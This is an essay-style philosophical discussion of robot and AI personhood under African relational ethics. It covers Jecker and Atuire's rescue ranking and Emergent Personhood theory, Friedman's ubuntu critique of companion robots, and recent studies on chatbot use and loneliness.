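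Jecker and Atuire's example of the weak form is Metz's theory. If Klara could be both a subject and an object of community, Metz would give her the same standing as a typical human adult, but they would still rank her lower.

### The exception for perpetrators of genocide

The authors would save Klara or Klara-Q+ before an "unreformable" Adolf Hitler or Slobodan Milošević, the former Serbian leader. They explain that other things are not equal here, because these men destroyed human communities and committed genocide and war crimes. The men would still be objects of moral concern, but their crimes would override the usual preference for humans.

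This explanation fits the ranking, but it doesn't show that the robot matters very much. Suppose the choice were between Hitler and a robot vacuum cleaner. Someone who feared that Hitler would kill again, or thought he had lost any claim to be rescued, might leave him to die and save the vacuum cleaner. We could learn something about Klara from the example involving her only if there were perpetrators whom we should abandon for her but not for a household appliance.

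Gordon objected that the exception is arbitrary. According to Jecker and colleagues, he asked why a rescuer should prefer robots only to perpetrators on this scale and not to humans who have killed fewer people. He also questioned whether Jecker and colleagues would judge African warlords as harshly as Hitler and Milošević. They answer the second point convincingly. They would make the same choice if the human were Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, or Joseph Kony, the Ugandan rebel leader, and they used Hitler and Milošević because readers around the world know who they are.

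They answer the first point with a new reason. They write that they prefer highly prosocial robots to these perpetrators because the robots are persons and the perpetrators are not. They add that the number of victims alone does not settle the matter, since Adam killed nobody and still failed to be a person.

This makes the exception less arbitrary by replacing a few notorious names with a principle, but the principle applies to far too many people. The authors accept that human beings can fail to become persons, and Adam failed by deliberately bringing grief to his family, which is far less serious than genocide. If a man did the same to his relatives, the principle would put Klara ahead of him. It would also put her ahead of Wiredu's lazy man, whose neighbours say he is not a person.

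Babies are an even harder case. The authors treat Josie as a person, but they also say that humans become persons "not at first" and only with constant effort. If Josie had a newborn brother, he would not yet be a person, and by their second reason, a rescuer should save Klara instead of him. They surely don't intend this, and it contradicts their rule that humans come first when other things are equal, since the baby has done nothing that could make them unequal.

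The authors also mention how terrible ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity are. If that is the real reason for the exception, the baby and the lazy man keep their priority, but Gordon can ask again about someone who has murdered two people. The best reply may be that a wrongdoer's claim to be rescued weakens gradually as the crimes get worse, which would make the boundary imprecise but not arbitrary. But the authors would then have to say whether a rescuer may ever leave an ordinary murderer to die in order to save Klara, and they could no longer settle this by pointing out that she is a person and he is not.

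### Speciesism and the human family

Peter Singer uses the word "speciesism" for letting the interests of one's own species override the greater interests of others, and compares it with racism and sexism. Jecker and Atuire reply that celebrating a shared humanity is no more objectionable than supporting Black pride or girl power. In their view, putting humans first becomes hateful when it comes with extreme cruelty to outsiders, as in factory farming.

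The comparison with Black pride doesn't support a rule about whom to rescue, because Black pride is a demand for respect that others have denied, not a claim that rescuers should save Black people first. A rescuer who leaves Klara behind may not be cruel, but if Klara has high moral standing, the rescuer still needs a good reason for saving the human instead.

The authors' main answer is that they favour humans because of a relationship, the "tie of birth" between human beings, and not because of their species. Jecker and colleagues give a similar answer when Gordon asks about a human and a robot who score equally on their scale of personhood. They prefer the human because they are human themselves, which connects them to other humans in morally significant ways. They concede that aliens with no relation to humans would lack this reason and might reasonably judge differently.

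McMahan (2005), the philosopher they cite for this answer, does not accept it. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, he attributes the argument to T. M. Scanlon, who held that being "of human born" is a strong reason for other humans to treat someone as one of them. McMahan agrees that some relationships, such as the one between parent and child, create moral reasons, but only for the people in them. He doubts that belonging to the same species is such a relationship, because it is neither close nor personal and doesn't require shared values. He thinks it most resembles belonging to the same race, which is a bad reason for favouring anyone.

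Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, quotes the earlier book by McMahan on which Jecker and Atuire rely. McMahan wrote there that shared species membership, if it matters in itself, has "only minimal moral significance". That might be enough to break a tie between Josie and an equally sociable robot, but it seems too little to put every human above Klara-Q+, however much better she became at relating to people.

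Grau defends a richer idea of humanity, which includes biology but goes beyond it. He points out that people who argue against nationalism by saying "we are all human beings" are not talking about biology. This richer idea would give the authors a stronger reason to favour humans, but it also draws on language, culture and a shared way of life, and Klara takes part in all of these. She would still not be human, but she would be much less of an outsider than she is under the biological idea.

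Nothing so far explains why a robot should save the human. Earlier in their paper, the authors considered justifying their rule by saying that all humans belong to one "human family", but they rejected this because it seemed to imply that robots should favour other robots. Their answer to the charge of speciesism faces the same difficulty because it depends on the same kind of family tie.

Klara has a reason to save Josie, because Josie is her friend. But suppose a rescue robot must choose between a human stranger and a robot it has worked with for years. Friendship gives the rescuer a reason to save the other robot, and so does kinship, if robots have kin. Unlike an alien, the rescuer was built by humans and may live among them, but these facts don't obviously give it a reason to put every human first.

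McMahan mentions an indirect reason that might help when he discusses how Martians should treat humans with very severe cognitive disabilities. Even if Martians had no direct reason to favour these humans over animals, they might have to treat them well out of respect for the people related to them, much as they should be careful with people's pets. Similarly, a robot could save the stranger for the sake of the stranger's family. But this reason would be weaker for a stranger with no family, and people may be attached to the other robot too.

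The authors could say instead that engineers should build robots to put humans first. This is a sensible policy, and it fits their view that designers should keep human communities in mind. But it gives only the engineers, not the robot, a reason to put humans first. If the robot is a person, the engineers would be making it follow a ranking they can justify only from a human point of view.

### Bomb-disposal robots in Iraq

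Jecker and Atuire also describe a real case in which people had to choose between risking robots and risking humans. During the Iraq war, American forces sent large numbers of PackBots, made by iRobot, to defuse improvised bombs. The robots often lost limbs and went to "robot hospitals" for repair. Soldiers gave medals to damaged robots, organised missions to retrieve them and held funerals for them. But the military did not hesitate to send robots on life-threatening missions in place of human soldiers.

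The authors think the PackBots were not mere objects like toasters, because they served their communities as honourably as soldiers do. They take the decision to send the robots to the bombs as a sign that people valued human soldiers more. The case is good evidence that people can honour and even mourn a machine while still thinking it right to risk it before a person.

A mechanic at a repair yard in Baghdad compared the job to being an emergency doctor and described the fear in soldiers' eyes when they thought they might leave without a robot. That fear is weak evidence about what the robots were owed. The soldiers could have felt it without caring about the robot for its own sake, because a unit without a robot might have to send a person to the bomb.

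The PackBot case also doesn't favour the authors' theory over its rivals. Human operators controlled PackBots remotely, and the robots had no loyalty or kindness of their own, so they would fail the authors' test for personhood. Someone who bases moral standing on sentience would send them to the bombs just as readily. Choosing between Klara and Josie is hard because Klara seems to have the qualities that matter, and a soldier deciding whether to send a PackBot did not face that problem.

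The missions to retrieve damaged robots are harder to interpret. If soldiers risked their lives to recover a robot, that goes against the general preference the paper describes for saving humans over robots. But they may have wanted the robot back only because it could save lives the next day.

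## Zombies and robots under Emergent Personhood

In 2022, Jecker and Atuire accepted that human beings can fail to become persons, which implied that a newborn baby is not one yet. They changed their minds in *What Is a Person?* (2025), which presents a theory they call Emergent Personhood. They now argue that every human being is equally a person from birth to death and cannot lose this status. They still think a robot can be a person, and they don't require it to be conscious.

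Jecker and Atuire address an old problem in African philosophy. Accounts like Menkiti's emphasize achieved excellence, so something else must protect the baby and the lazy man. The innate worth emphasized in accounts like Gyekye's protects everyone but seems to have little to do with relationships. Jecker and Atuire want relationships to be the source of a worth that everybody has.

### Five contrasts and what emerges

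The *Journal of Medical Ethics* printed a symposium on the book in April 2025. In their summary for it, Jecker and Atuire (2025), in *Authors meet critics*, compare African and Western ideas of personhood on five points:

- Extrinsic or intrinsic: whether a person's worth comes from relationships or from something inside, such as reason or consciousness.
- Earned or unearned: whether people have to do anything to get it.
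- Scalar or binary: whether it comes in degrees.
- Changing or stable: whether it can grow or shrink during a life.
- Foundational or derivative: whether it is basic or follows from something else.

On the first four points, African accounts tend towards the first answer and Western accounts towards the second. Emergent Personhood combines them by holding that human worth comes from relationships, as in much African thought, but is also unearned, equal and stable. The fifth point is harder to settle, because emergent worth depends on something else but is also supposed to be new.

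According to *What is a person?*, the African and Western traditions didn't have to diverge. The paper finds strong similarities between African philosophy and early Greek and Roman thought, before Christianity became dominant in the West. The Latin *persona* meant an actor's mask, or the part someone plays in life. Christians later based personhood on the belief that God made all human beings, and only human beings, in his image. Secular philosophers, the paper argues, seem to have no equivalent reason for holding that all and only humans are persons. Emergent Personhood still holds that all humans are persons, but drops the claim that only humans are.

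A property is emergent when a whole has it and its parts do not. For example, water is liquid although no single water molecule is. In Jecker and Atuire's theory, the base consists of social processes that involve human beings. A being emerges from these processes that is more than the sum of its relationships and has its own identity and the highest moral worth, neither of which the base had.

Under Emergent Personhood, Josie's worth belongs to Josie herself. This improves on Klara's idea that what made Josie special was inside the people who loved her. If Josie's worth were just their love, she would matter less whenever they loved her less.

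Personhood still depends on its base, however. Under Emergent Personhood, human personhood ends when someone declares a death, because the declaration ends the associations between human beings that allowed it to arise. By the same reasoning, a robot's personhood might end when its relationships do, so it is doubtful whether the theory would protect Klara in the scrapyard any better than the 2022 account did.

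The comparison with water also leaves unexplained why talking, eating and caring for one another should produce a being whom it would be gravely wrong to destroy. Chemists can explain why a large number of molecules sliding past one another behave as a liquid, but calling worth emergent identifies where it appears without explaining why. Philosophers who base moral standing on sentience face a similar question, but they can answer that suffering is bad for whoever suffers.

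### A tie to all humankind

In his symposium contribution, *Jecker and Atuire's African reflections on being a person*, Metz explains why a new theory of human worth would be welcome. Many people believe that all human beings have full and equal moral standing from birth, if not earlier, until death. Kantians struggle to justify this for people who cannot reason well enough. John Stuart Mill and Peter Singer have similar trouble with people who lack the more sophisticated pleasures or desires that their theories emphasize. Even a cruder utilitarianism, which requires only some pleasure or desire, excludes an adult in a persistent vegetative state.

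Metz reports that Jecker and Atuire's solution is a "family-like tie" that connects each living human being with the whole of humankind. The tie is an objective fact about people, so it doesn't depend on anyone recognising it or fulfilling obligations. A newborn baby, a woman with a severe cognitive disability and a hermit whom everyone has forgotten therefore all have it. Metz had used the hermit as an objection to theories that rely on actual relationships. This theory avoids the objection because no one can leave the relationship it counts.

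In 2022, Jecker and Atuire used the "tie of birth" to explain why humans should favour other humans, including those with severe cognitive impairments. Under Emergent Personhood, a tie of this kind has a larger role, because it makes every human being a person.

Metz finds that the book describes the tie in three ways. Sometimes it is descent from other human beings, sometimes it is being the same kind of being and sharing a human kind of life, and sometimes it is the fact that each of us has mattered to someone. He believes that the three descriptions would not apply to the same beings and that they explain differently why those beings matter. A few cases support this, including that of an anencephalic infant, which Metz himself discusses.

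| Version of the tie | Newborn whom nobody wanted | Anencephalic infant with loving parents | Klara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent from human beings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sharing a human kind of life | Only just beginning to | Doubtful | To some extent |
| Having mattered to someone | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |

Descent is the only version that clearly includes every human being, and it excludes every robot. It also resembles an idea Atuire had earlier described among the Bulsa, that people deserve respect partly because each is somebody's child. If the test is having mattered to someone, Klara qualifies, but an unwanted newborn's standing depends on whether a midwife or a passer-by cared about the child. One could reply that any baby who survives must have mattered to whoever fed it. That is probably true of most babies, though a person can feed a child for money, and a baby who lived only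 an hour might have mattered to nobody.

So the theory seems to need one route to personhood for humans and another for robots. Jecker and Atuire do distinguish human from non-human persons, and two routes to the same status can be coherent, but these two have little in common. Klara spent years looking after Josie, whereas a newborn has no shared history with the several billion strangers it is tied to. If the newborn's tie is enough for the highest moral worth, it is puzzling that a robot should need a much closer one.

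Metz also questions the belief that the theory is meant to justify. He accepts that human beings have dignity but doubts that an anencephalic infant does, because it cannot relate to others, or be an object of relationship for them, in the ways he considers important. People could still have duties concerning the infant for the sake of others, and it might have partial moral standing of its own, so he doesn't conclude that they may do whatever they like with it, such as using it for compost.

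Metz expects Jecker and Atuire to answer that one exception leads to others, and he mentions people with Alzheimer's disease. Jecker and Atuire's theory handles this case well, since dementia cannot weaken a tie that never depended on memory. They explicitly reject the view that older adults with intellectual impairments have less standing. Metz suggests that partial standing might protect people well enough, but he admits that anyone who ranks human beings would have to avoid the elitism of Nietzsche and of the Nazis. Jecker and Atuire's reply to critics, *Emergent personhood* (2025), appeared in the same issue.

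Emergent Personhood allows that a machine without any consciousness can be a person, so the infant's lack of consciousness is no reason to deny that the infant is one. It would therefore be awkward to concede that the infant is not a person.

### Humans can no longer fail

Jecker and colleagues can no longer justify saving Klara before a perpetrator of genocide by saying that only Klara is a person. If living human beings cannot lose their personhood, Milošević was a person until he died. His crimes might still affect whom to rescue, but the reason would have to be something like what he deserved or might do next.

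This brings the authors closer to Wiredu, who held that calling someone "not a person" judges their character and does not affect their right to life. It also avoids the worst result of the 2022 account, which might have required a rescuer to save Klara before Josie's newborn brother.

The drawback of Emergent Personhood is that it no longer judges humans and robots by the same standard. Charlie remains a person after smashing Adam with a hammer, while Adam would still need to qualify through his relationships. Gordon had already alleged favouritism towards one species when a human and a robot scored equally. That charge is harder to answer under a theory that requires only the robot to qualify.

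According to Jecker and Atuire, Emergent Personhood allows many kinds of beings and objects to be persons "yet prioritises humans". They intend it to be compelling for human beings and don't aspire to an ethics for all rational creatures. They hold that extraterrestrials, if any exist, can acquire personhood as non-human beings on earth do, through relationships with humans.

Admitting that one reasons from a human position is reasonable, but some non-humans might be able to follow the argument. Suppose Klara asked why Josie's brother was a person on the day he was born, while she had to wait to become one. If she is a person by now, she seems to be owed a reason, and an answer that only humans are expected to find compelling would not give her much of one.

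### Two zombies next door to each other

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that behaves like a human being but feels nothing. In the usual version, it is also physically identical to a human. When it stubs its toe, it shouts and hops about but feels no pain. Philosophers mostly use zombies to argue about whether consciousness is something more than the physical workings of the brain. Jecker and Atuire use them to ask a moral question in the part of their chapter on zombies and robots titled "Are Zombies Persons?"

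Under Emergent Personhood, as in some African views, being a person doesn't require consciousness, so a zombie's lack of experience doesn't disqualify it. The theory's proponents conclude that artificial entities without conscious states can also be persons, "if they stand in sufficiently close, prosocial relationships with human beings". This follows from the theory's claim that worth emerges from relationships and not from capacities inside a being.

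Imagine a zombie girl with ordinary human parents, and a robot that looks and acts exactly as she does. Neither has ever felt anything. If the human tie is descent, the girl is a person from birth and will remain one even if she grows up to be cruel. The robot will become a person only if it forms close and kind relationships, and until then it has a lower standing than the girl, even though the two don't differ in behavior or inner life.

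Emergent Personhood could accommodate this, because the theory is supposed to depend on relationships and the girl has parents. But the robot has makers, and perhaps a family that bought it and is fond of it. To explain why parents count at once while these people count only after a while, the theory would need a claim about birth beyond the fact that it connects one being with others.

"Sufficiently close" is also hard to apply. A robot that has lived with a family for ten years presumably qualifies, and a chatbot that someone has used twice presumably does not. If a robot's personhood is all or nothing, it must begin at a particular moment, but no clear event marks that moment as birth does for humans. If a robot's personhood comes in degrees instead, then robots and humans don't have the same status after all. Vague boundaries are common in ethics, and this one doesn't refute the view,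 but it would determine whether a family may throw the robot away.

The word "prosocial" is harder to interpret. *What Is a Person?* strongly supports personhood for a wide range of animals, soils, rocks and ecosystems. Rocks cannot be kind or loyal, so if they can be persons, perhaps a relationship is prosocial when it is good for the human community, whatever the other party does. That reading would cover a sacred rock where a village gathers, and also a much-loved fishing boat. It could even cover a robot without any virtues, as long as living with it did people good. Alternatively, prosocial conduct may matter for robots but not for rocks, in which case robots face a stricter test because they can act.

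Sakr (2025), in *Not all persons are persons, yet some non-persons are persons*, finds the relational account compelling but thinks it leaves unclear whether "person" means a moral being who deserves respect or a legal entity with rights and duties. Companies, ships and charities are legally persons because this is useful, and nobody thinks they have dignity. Legislators could likewise give an AI system limited legal personhood to settle who pays when it causes damage, without deciding whether the system matters for its own sake.

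Jecker and Atuire are writing about moral worth, so this is more advice on how to use their theory than an objection to it. The advice is good, because a parliament that made companion robots legal persons would not be endorsing Emergent Personhood by doing so, and a robot could be a moral person and still have no legal rights, as has happened to many human beings.

Sakr adds that politics and culture shape legal recognition but not moral personhood. Under the theory, this is easy to accept for human beings, since their tie holds whatever anyone thinks. It is harder to accept for robots, because a robot's worth is supposed to emerge from its relationships with people, and whether families let a machine into their lives depends on what they have grown up with and how companies sell it.

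### Whether care needs feeling

The claim that persons need not feel anything goes back to the 2022 paper. Jecker and Atuire considered the objection that Klara is a "faux person", who can act compassionately without being compassionate. They quoted the philosopher Mark Kingwell, who wrote that philosophers disagree about whether robots can be conscious but agree that a robot would have to be conscious to be a person.

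They deny that any such agreement exists. The African relational views they draw on do not generally include the requirement, and neither do many Eastern and Indigenous attitudes to nature. They also cite Western writers on the environment, such as Albert Schweitzer, who taught reverence for all life, and Aldo Leopold, who valued the biotic community as a whole. They quote Gordon, later their critic, who argued that nobody understands even human consciousness well enough to use it in judging machines.

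The environmental examples are good evidence that a thing may count morally without being sentient, but they are not evidence about personhood. Schweitzer could revere an insect without believing that killing it was as bad as killing a man. Gordon's point is about what we can know. A doctor who can't tell whether an unresponsive patient is in pain has a practical problem, but any pain matters just as much as if she could detect it. The appeal to African views is stronger, but it shows only what some traditions hold, and a critic can still ask whether they are right.

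The paper makes a more direct argument about care, drawing on Meacham and Studley's work on robot caregivers. In their view, real care depends on a caring environment, which the right expressive movements can create even if the carer has no matching thoughts or emotions.

This is plausible from the patient's side. A privately bored nurse who lifts a frightened man gently enough to calm him has given him good care. But the question about Klara concerns the carer. If people learned that the nurse despised her patients, they would probably still say that she looked after them well, but they would stop calling her kind. The 2022 account made kindness and other prosocial virtues necessary for personhood, so under that account Klara must be kind as well as act kindly to be a person.

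Perhaps someone can have a caring disposition without feeling anything. A person whose emotions have been flat for years may visit a sick neighbour every week, notice what he needs and give up her own plans to fetch it. She feels no warmth, but she isn't pretending, because his needs determine what she does. A robot might have a stable disposition of this kind, which would be more than the outward form of care but less than what most people mean by compassion.

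Philosophers also dispute whether a zombie could be morally responsible. In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Madva (2019) argues against Neil Levy's view that responsibility requires only access consciousness, the availability of information to an agent for deliberation and action. Levy distinguishes this from phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. A zombie could have access consciousness, so on Levy's view it could deserve praise for helping a neighbour and blame for robbing him. If Levy is right, a zombie could at least earn the kind of praise that Kaunda gave Thatcher.

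Even so, earning praise is different from being someone whom others can wrong. Suppose a family and their unfeeling robot are devoted to each other, and all the human members die in an accident. A stranger then switches the robot off. It feels no fear or disappointment, and nobody is left to miss it. If switching it off before the accident would have been comparable to killing a human being, most of the reasons that come easily to mind, such as the children's grief, concerned the family. Under Emergent Personhood, the robot would have had a worth and an identity of its own, but since it has no feelings, it is hard to say what that worth obliges the stranger to do.

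Mogensen offers an answer from outside the relational tradition in *Once More Without Feeling*. He separates a morality that protects a being's welfare from a morality of respect, which recognises rational agents' authority to direct their own lives, even unwisely. He argues that an individual's autonomy could deserve respect even if nothing is good or bad for that individual. This might be true of an unfeeling robot with plans of its own, in which case the stranger would have wronged it by overriding its decision to carry on.

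This would protect the robot after its family had gone, which Emergent Personhood may not do. But it bases standing on a capacity in the robot, so it would not protect a perfectly obedient companion that had no plans, however much everyone loved it.

### The example of ancestors

Duties to ancestors are the best African example of duties to non-sentient beings. In 2022, Jecker and Atuire described ancestors as non-sentient and, following Menkiti, said that the living have duties to them for as long as the ties between them last. If relationships can sustain duties to the dead, perhaps they can also sustain duties to robots.

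But many people who honour their ancestors think of them as having feelings. They pour out drinks for them, ask them for help and worry about making them angry. To these people, an ancestor is aware of what the living do, and so is quite unlike a zombie.

Someone who thinks that the dead are aware of nothing can still explain duties to them by pointing to their lives before death. If a son promises his dying mother that he will look after her grave and later sells the plot, he lets down the woman who, when alive, wanted this and trusted him to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether it is possible to wrong the dead, but those who think so usually have a case like this in mind. A robot that has never felt anything has no such past. The parallel would be much closer for a robot that had once been conscious and no longer was.

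The fading of the duties is better evidence that they come from a relationship than the duties themselves are. If they depended only on what the mother wanted when she was alive, it would be odd for them to disappear when her last connection with the community did, since her wishes would be just as real a part of the past. A duty that comes from a relationship should end with the relationship. But the duties might also fade because, after several generations, nobody knows what she wanted or what anyone promised her, so nobody can carry out her wishes.

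Under Emergent Personhood, a human being's high moral status ends with the declaration of death. In the book, Jecker and Atuire still discuss what people owe to the newly dead and to ancestors, but an ancestor is no longer a person. The example of ancestors can therefore support at most a lesser standing for a being that feels nothing.

A family might talk to a dead grandmother every evening, ask for her advice and settle quarrels by considering what she would have said. She has no consciousness, but she has a close and beneficial place in the lives of human beings, so she nearly fits the description of a robot that Emergent Personhood counts as a person. The obvious difference is that the robot answers. If answering is what matters, there is a good reason to treat the robot differently from the grandmother, but the theory would then need another explanation for the rocks.

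## Harmony, a companion robot that replaces a human partner

The 2019 documentary *Hi AI!* follows Chuck, a man from Texas who tries to start a romantic relationship with Harmony, a humanoid sex robot made by Realbotix. The film shows them having morning coffee, sitting by a campfire and taking a road trip. In *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, Friedman (2022) uses ubuntu to ask how such a relationship affects Chuck, not whether Harmony could become a person. She worries that he may fall short of achieved personhood if Harmony replaces the people he would otherwise have known.

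Her main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. We become more fully human through humane relations with other human beings.
2. We cannot have humane relations with humanoid robots.
3. So we cannot become more fully human through relations with humanoid robots.

Being "fully human" here means having achieved personhood. "Humane relations" is the philosopher Mogobe Ramose's term for relationships in which people recognise one another's humanity.

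A relationship with Harmony doesn't make Chuck more fully human, but neither does sleeping or mending a roof, so this doesn't yet show that he is doing anything wrong. Friedman therefore adds a claim from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson that people have limited time and attention for social relationships. If Chuck spends his evenings with Harmony, he has fewer evenings for other people and fewer chances to grow morally. In ubuntu, this growth is a duty. The philosopher Augustine Shutte calls becoming more fully human our "deepest moral obligation" and says that it means entering further into community with others. Chuck would neglect this duty by withdrawing from that community.

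Friedman uses "crowding out" to describe individual cases in which someone spends so much time with a robot that they see much less of other people. She does not predict that robots will replace human company for everybody.

### Three marks of a humane relationship

Writers on ubuntu list many traits of good character, including hospitality, vulnerability and toughness. Friedman concentrates on equality, reciprocity and solidarity because they are easy to apply to robots. She takes these three from the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke.

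Friedman argues that Harmony is not Chuck's equal because it does not belong to the human species and lacks the capacities that philosophers usually cite to explain human equality, such as autonomy, reason, moral thought and love. The philosopher John Danaher has suggested that a robot with powers similar to ours could be a friend and an equal. Friedman replies that no existing robot has such powers. She adds that friendship may require equal moral standing rather than similar powers, and that people design robots for their own use and can buy and sell them. Chuck owns Harmony even if he never treats it as a servant.

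Reciprocity fails because the bond runs in one direction. Chuck can come to care for Harmony, but Harmony only simulates caring for him.

Friedman uses Metz's idea that solidarity involves investing emotions in others. Chuck can feel solidarity with Harmony, but Harmony has no emotions to invest in him. Friedman also doubts that a nonhuman could understand human life well enough to identify with a person. Her other objections about reciprocity and solidarity depend on the claim that the robot feels nothing, so evidence against that claim would weaken them.

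Some humans also lack reason or moral thought. Friedman replies that humans share organic features that at least allow them to develop these capacities. That is true of babies but not of everyone with a severe brain injury, so it doesn't explain why such people are our equals.

### Robots that help people meet

Friedman considers the objection that a robot might help someone become fully human indirectly. Researchers designed the robot Kaspar to make autistic children more open to other people. In one community for older adults, social robots prompted residents to talk to each other and drew them into the shared spaces. Some writers think sex robots could help survivors of sexual trauma form intimate relationships again. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) gives a similar example, a six-week study in which AI companions reduced loneliness and made people feel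 more connected to their university.

Friedman accepts that this can happen, but replies that the child who practises with Kaspar grows morally through the people he meets afterwards, and that a robot can help in this way only if it doesn't replace them. Kaspar's team worried that some children might feel more comfortable with the robot than with other people and become less open to them.

The reply is fair, but it leaves Friedman with a modest claim. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm, 2023), a chapter she co-wrote, concludes that we cannot become fully human through relations with robots "alone", but hardly anyone has relations only with robots. If Chuck saw his friends as often as before, her argument would give him no reason to part with Harmony. She seems content with this, since she says the choice is not all or nothing and asks for care in how we design robots and where we use them.

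### Does moral growth require another human?

Friedman's first premise comes close to assuming her conclusion. She says that people can experience "genuinely human" equality, reciprocity and solidarity only with another human being. If human equality means equality between humans, this is true by definition, and the second premise follows from the fact that Harmony is a robot, whatever it can do. But the argument would then give no reason to doubt that equality, reciprocity and solidarity with something else could improve Chuck's character just as much.

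The saying that a person is a person through other persons doesn't settle whether only relationships with humans count, because it comes from communities in which only humans could hold a conversation. Jecker and Atuire also quote Sabelo Mhlambi's view that the relationships ubuntu values are "not just between humans" but extend to nature and the ancestors. Mhlambi's view doesn't refute Friedman, since someone could live in harmony with a river without becoming much kinder, but it does mean that she needs an argument for counting only relationships with humans.

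If the premise were only that people grow through equality, reciprocity and solidarity, whoever provides them, it would no longer be circular. But it would be too demanding if every relationship had to have all three. A woman who nurses her father through the last stages of dementia may get nothing back from him, and he may not recognise her. It would be odd to say that caring for him does nothing for her character, when helping relatives through illness is one of the reasons the Akan call someone "truly a person".

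Her father, however, has needs that don't wait until she feels like meeting them. This suggests a better reason for Friedman's worry. Other people get ill, disagree with us and want things we would rather not give, and we learn patience and generosity partly by dealing with this. Chuck can switch Harmony off when he is tired. Friedman also reviews Piercosma Bisconti's fear that people who get used to a robot that is always available for sex will come to expect the same of one another. This reason for worry does not depend on Harmony's species. It would apply less to a robot with needs of its own, and it would also apply to a human companion whom Chuck paid to agree with him.

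### What has changed since 2022

Friedman limits her second premise to the robots of her time. In 2025, Friedman, in *Artefacts of Change*, still described humanoid robots as relatively rudimentary. But conversational AI has improved greatly since 2022, and a companion doesn't need a convincing body to hold a good conversation. Some of her reasons have lasted better than others:

| Friedman's reason | Mark | How it applies to conversational AI in 2026 |
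|---|---|---|
| Robots are not human | Equality | Still true |
| People own them and can sell them | Equality | Still true |
| They cannot reason or act independently as humans do | Equality | Largely out of date |
| They do not care about people in return | Reciprocity | Depends on their inner states |
| They have no emotions to invest in others | Solidarity | Depends on their inner states |
| They do not understand what it is to be human | Solidarity | They can discuss human life in detail, but what they grasp of it is disputed |

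Friedman cites the view that rational thought requires self-consciousness, which robots lack. But AI systems now prove theorems, so either proving theorems does not require self-consciousness or these systems have more self-consciousness than she supposed. If we reserved the word "reasoning" for conscious thinkers, the objection that robots cannot reason would also depend on inner states.

Reciprocity also has a less demanding meaning, which Nyholm gives as "If you do something for me, I will do something for you". A machine can satisfy this definition without feeling anything. The chapter reports Aimee van Wynsberghe's objection that such a relationship rests on deception, because the robot uses reciprocity only to win acceptance. That seems right if the robot is expressing an affection it doesn't have. Philosophers still disagree about whether it lacks the affection, which is the same question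 that the simulation objection raised about Wareham's machine.

Ownership is the most secure of Friedman's reasons because it doesn't depend on whether Harmony has feelings. If Harmony feels nothing, Chuck gets little practice in treating a partner as an equal, and if Harmony has feelings, he owns a partner who cannot leave, which would be worse for his character. Either way, he never has to behave well enough to make someone want to stay. The law could end this kind of ownership, but Friedman's point would hold until then.

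### Whether chatbots take time away from people

Friedman's claim about crowding out is empirical, but she offers it as a risk and doesn't measure it. The best recent test involved ordinary AI assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

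Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for longer reported more frequent in-person contact over the two weeks, by 0.18 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people normally differ), and their loneliness fell by 0.10 of a standard deviation more. These effects are small, but the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended. The average difference in time spent socialising was not statistically significant, although it grew over time. Participants did not work noticeably more or less.

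Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some of those who gave it up for two weeks said they had asked relatives, friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. The trial therefore suggests that using a machine can lead people to turn to each other less, even when nobody thinks of it as a companion. This is a wider problem than the one Friedman describes.

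The study does not show that heavy use is worse than moderate use. Stopping did not reduce loneliness more for people who spent more time on AI each day, although it did for people who had used ChatGPT for more months or years. About 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, but the results were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this.

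Evidence about companions is closer to Chuck's situation but weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person. But the researchers measured both things at the same time, so some users may have turned to chatbots because they were already isolated. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week experiment with 981 people and found that those who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day socialised less by the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, so existing isolation could explain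 this result too.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no overall harm from using a companion chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the chatbot Replika or playing word games, and the two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships. However, ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for other people, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who takes a robot on a road trip.

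None of these studies measured moral character, and a man might see fewer people but treat them better. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant finding. After three weeks with an AI system that readily affirmed their views, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Given the choice, most people preferred this kind of AI because it made them feel understood. This fits the worry about undemanding company, since people used to constant agreement may become less willing to put up with a friend who argues.

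### Turkle's worry and the call for better design

The sociologist Sherry Turkle thinks we have reached a "robotic moment", in which machines replace important human relationships, such as those with nannies and carers, and offer only an illusion of companionship. Jecker and Atuire consider her worry as an objection to their account. The fictional robot Klara enriches a family's life, but real machines may do the opposite by letting people "navigate intimacy by skirting it".

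They agree with Turkle that social robots harm human societies. They blame this partly on companies that design robots for profit, and they think people can and should design better ones. Stories such as Klara's help by showing what to aim for. In their view, under ubuntu designers should start from the needs of communities instead of trying to predict and change people's behaviour for money.

Designing a better robot is a reasonable response to a bad one, but it could make the robot more likely to crowd out human company. An owner would soon get bored with a clumsy companion but could spend every evening with one as attentive as Klara. Jecker and Atuire want robots to form close ties with particular people, which takes time. Their proposal also needs to require that a robot leave its owner with at least as much human company as before. Klara might meet this requirement, since she befriends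 Josie's boyfriend as well as Josie. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend that AI assistants actively support contact between people.

### Profit, community and dignity

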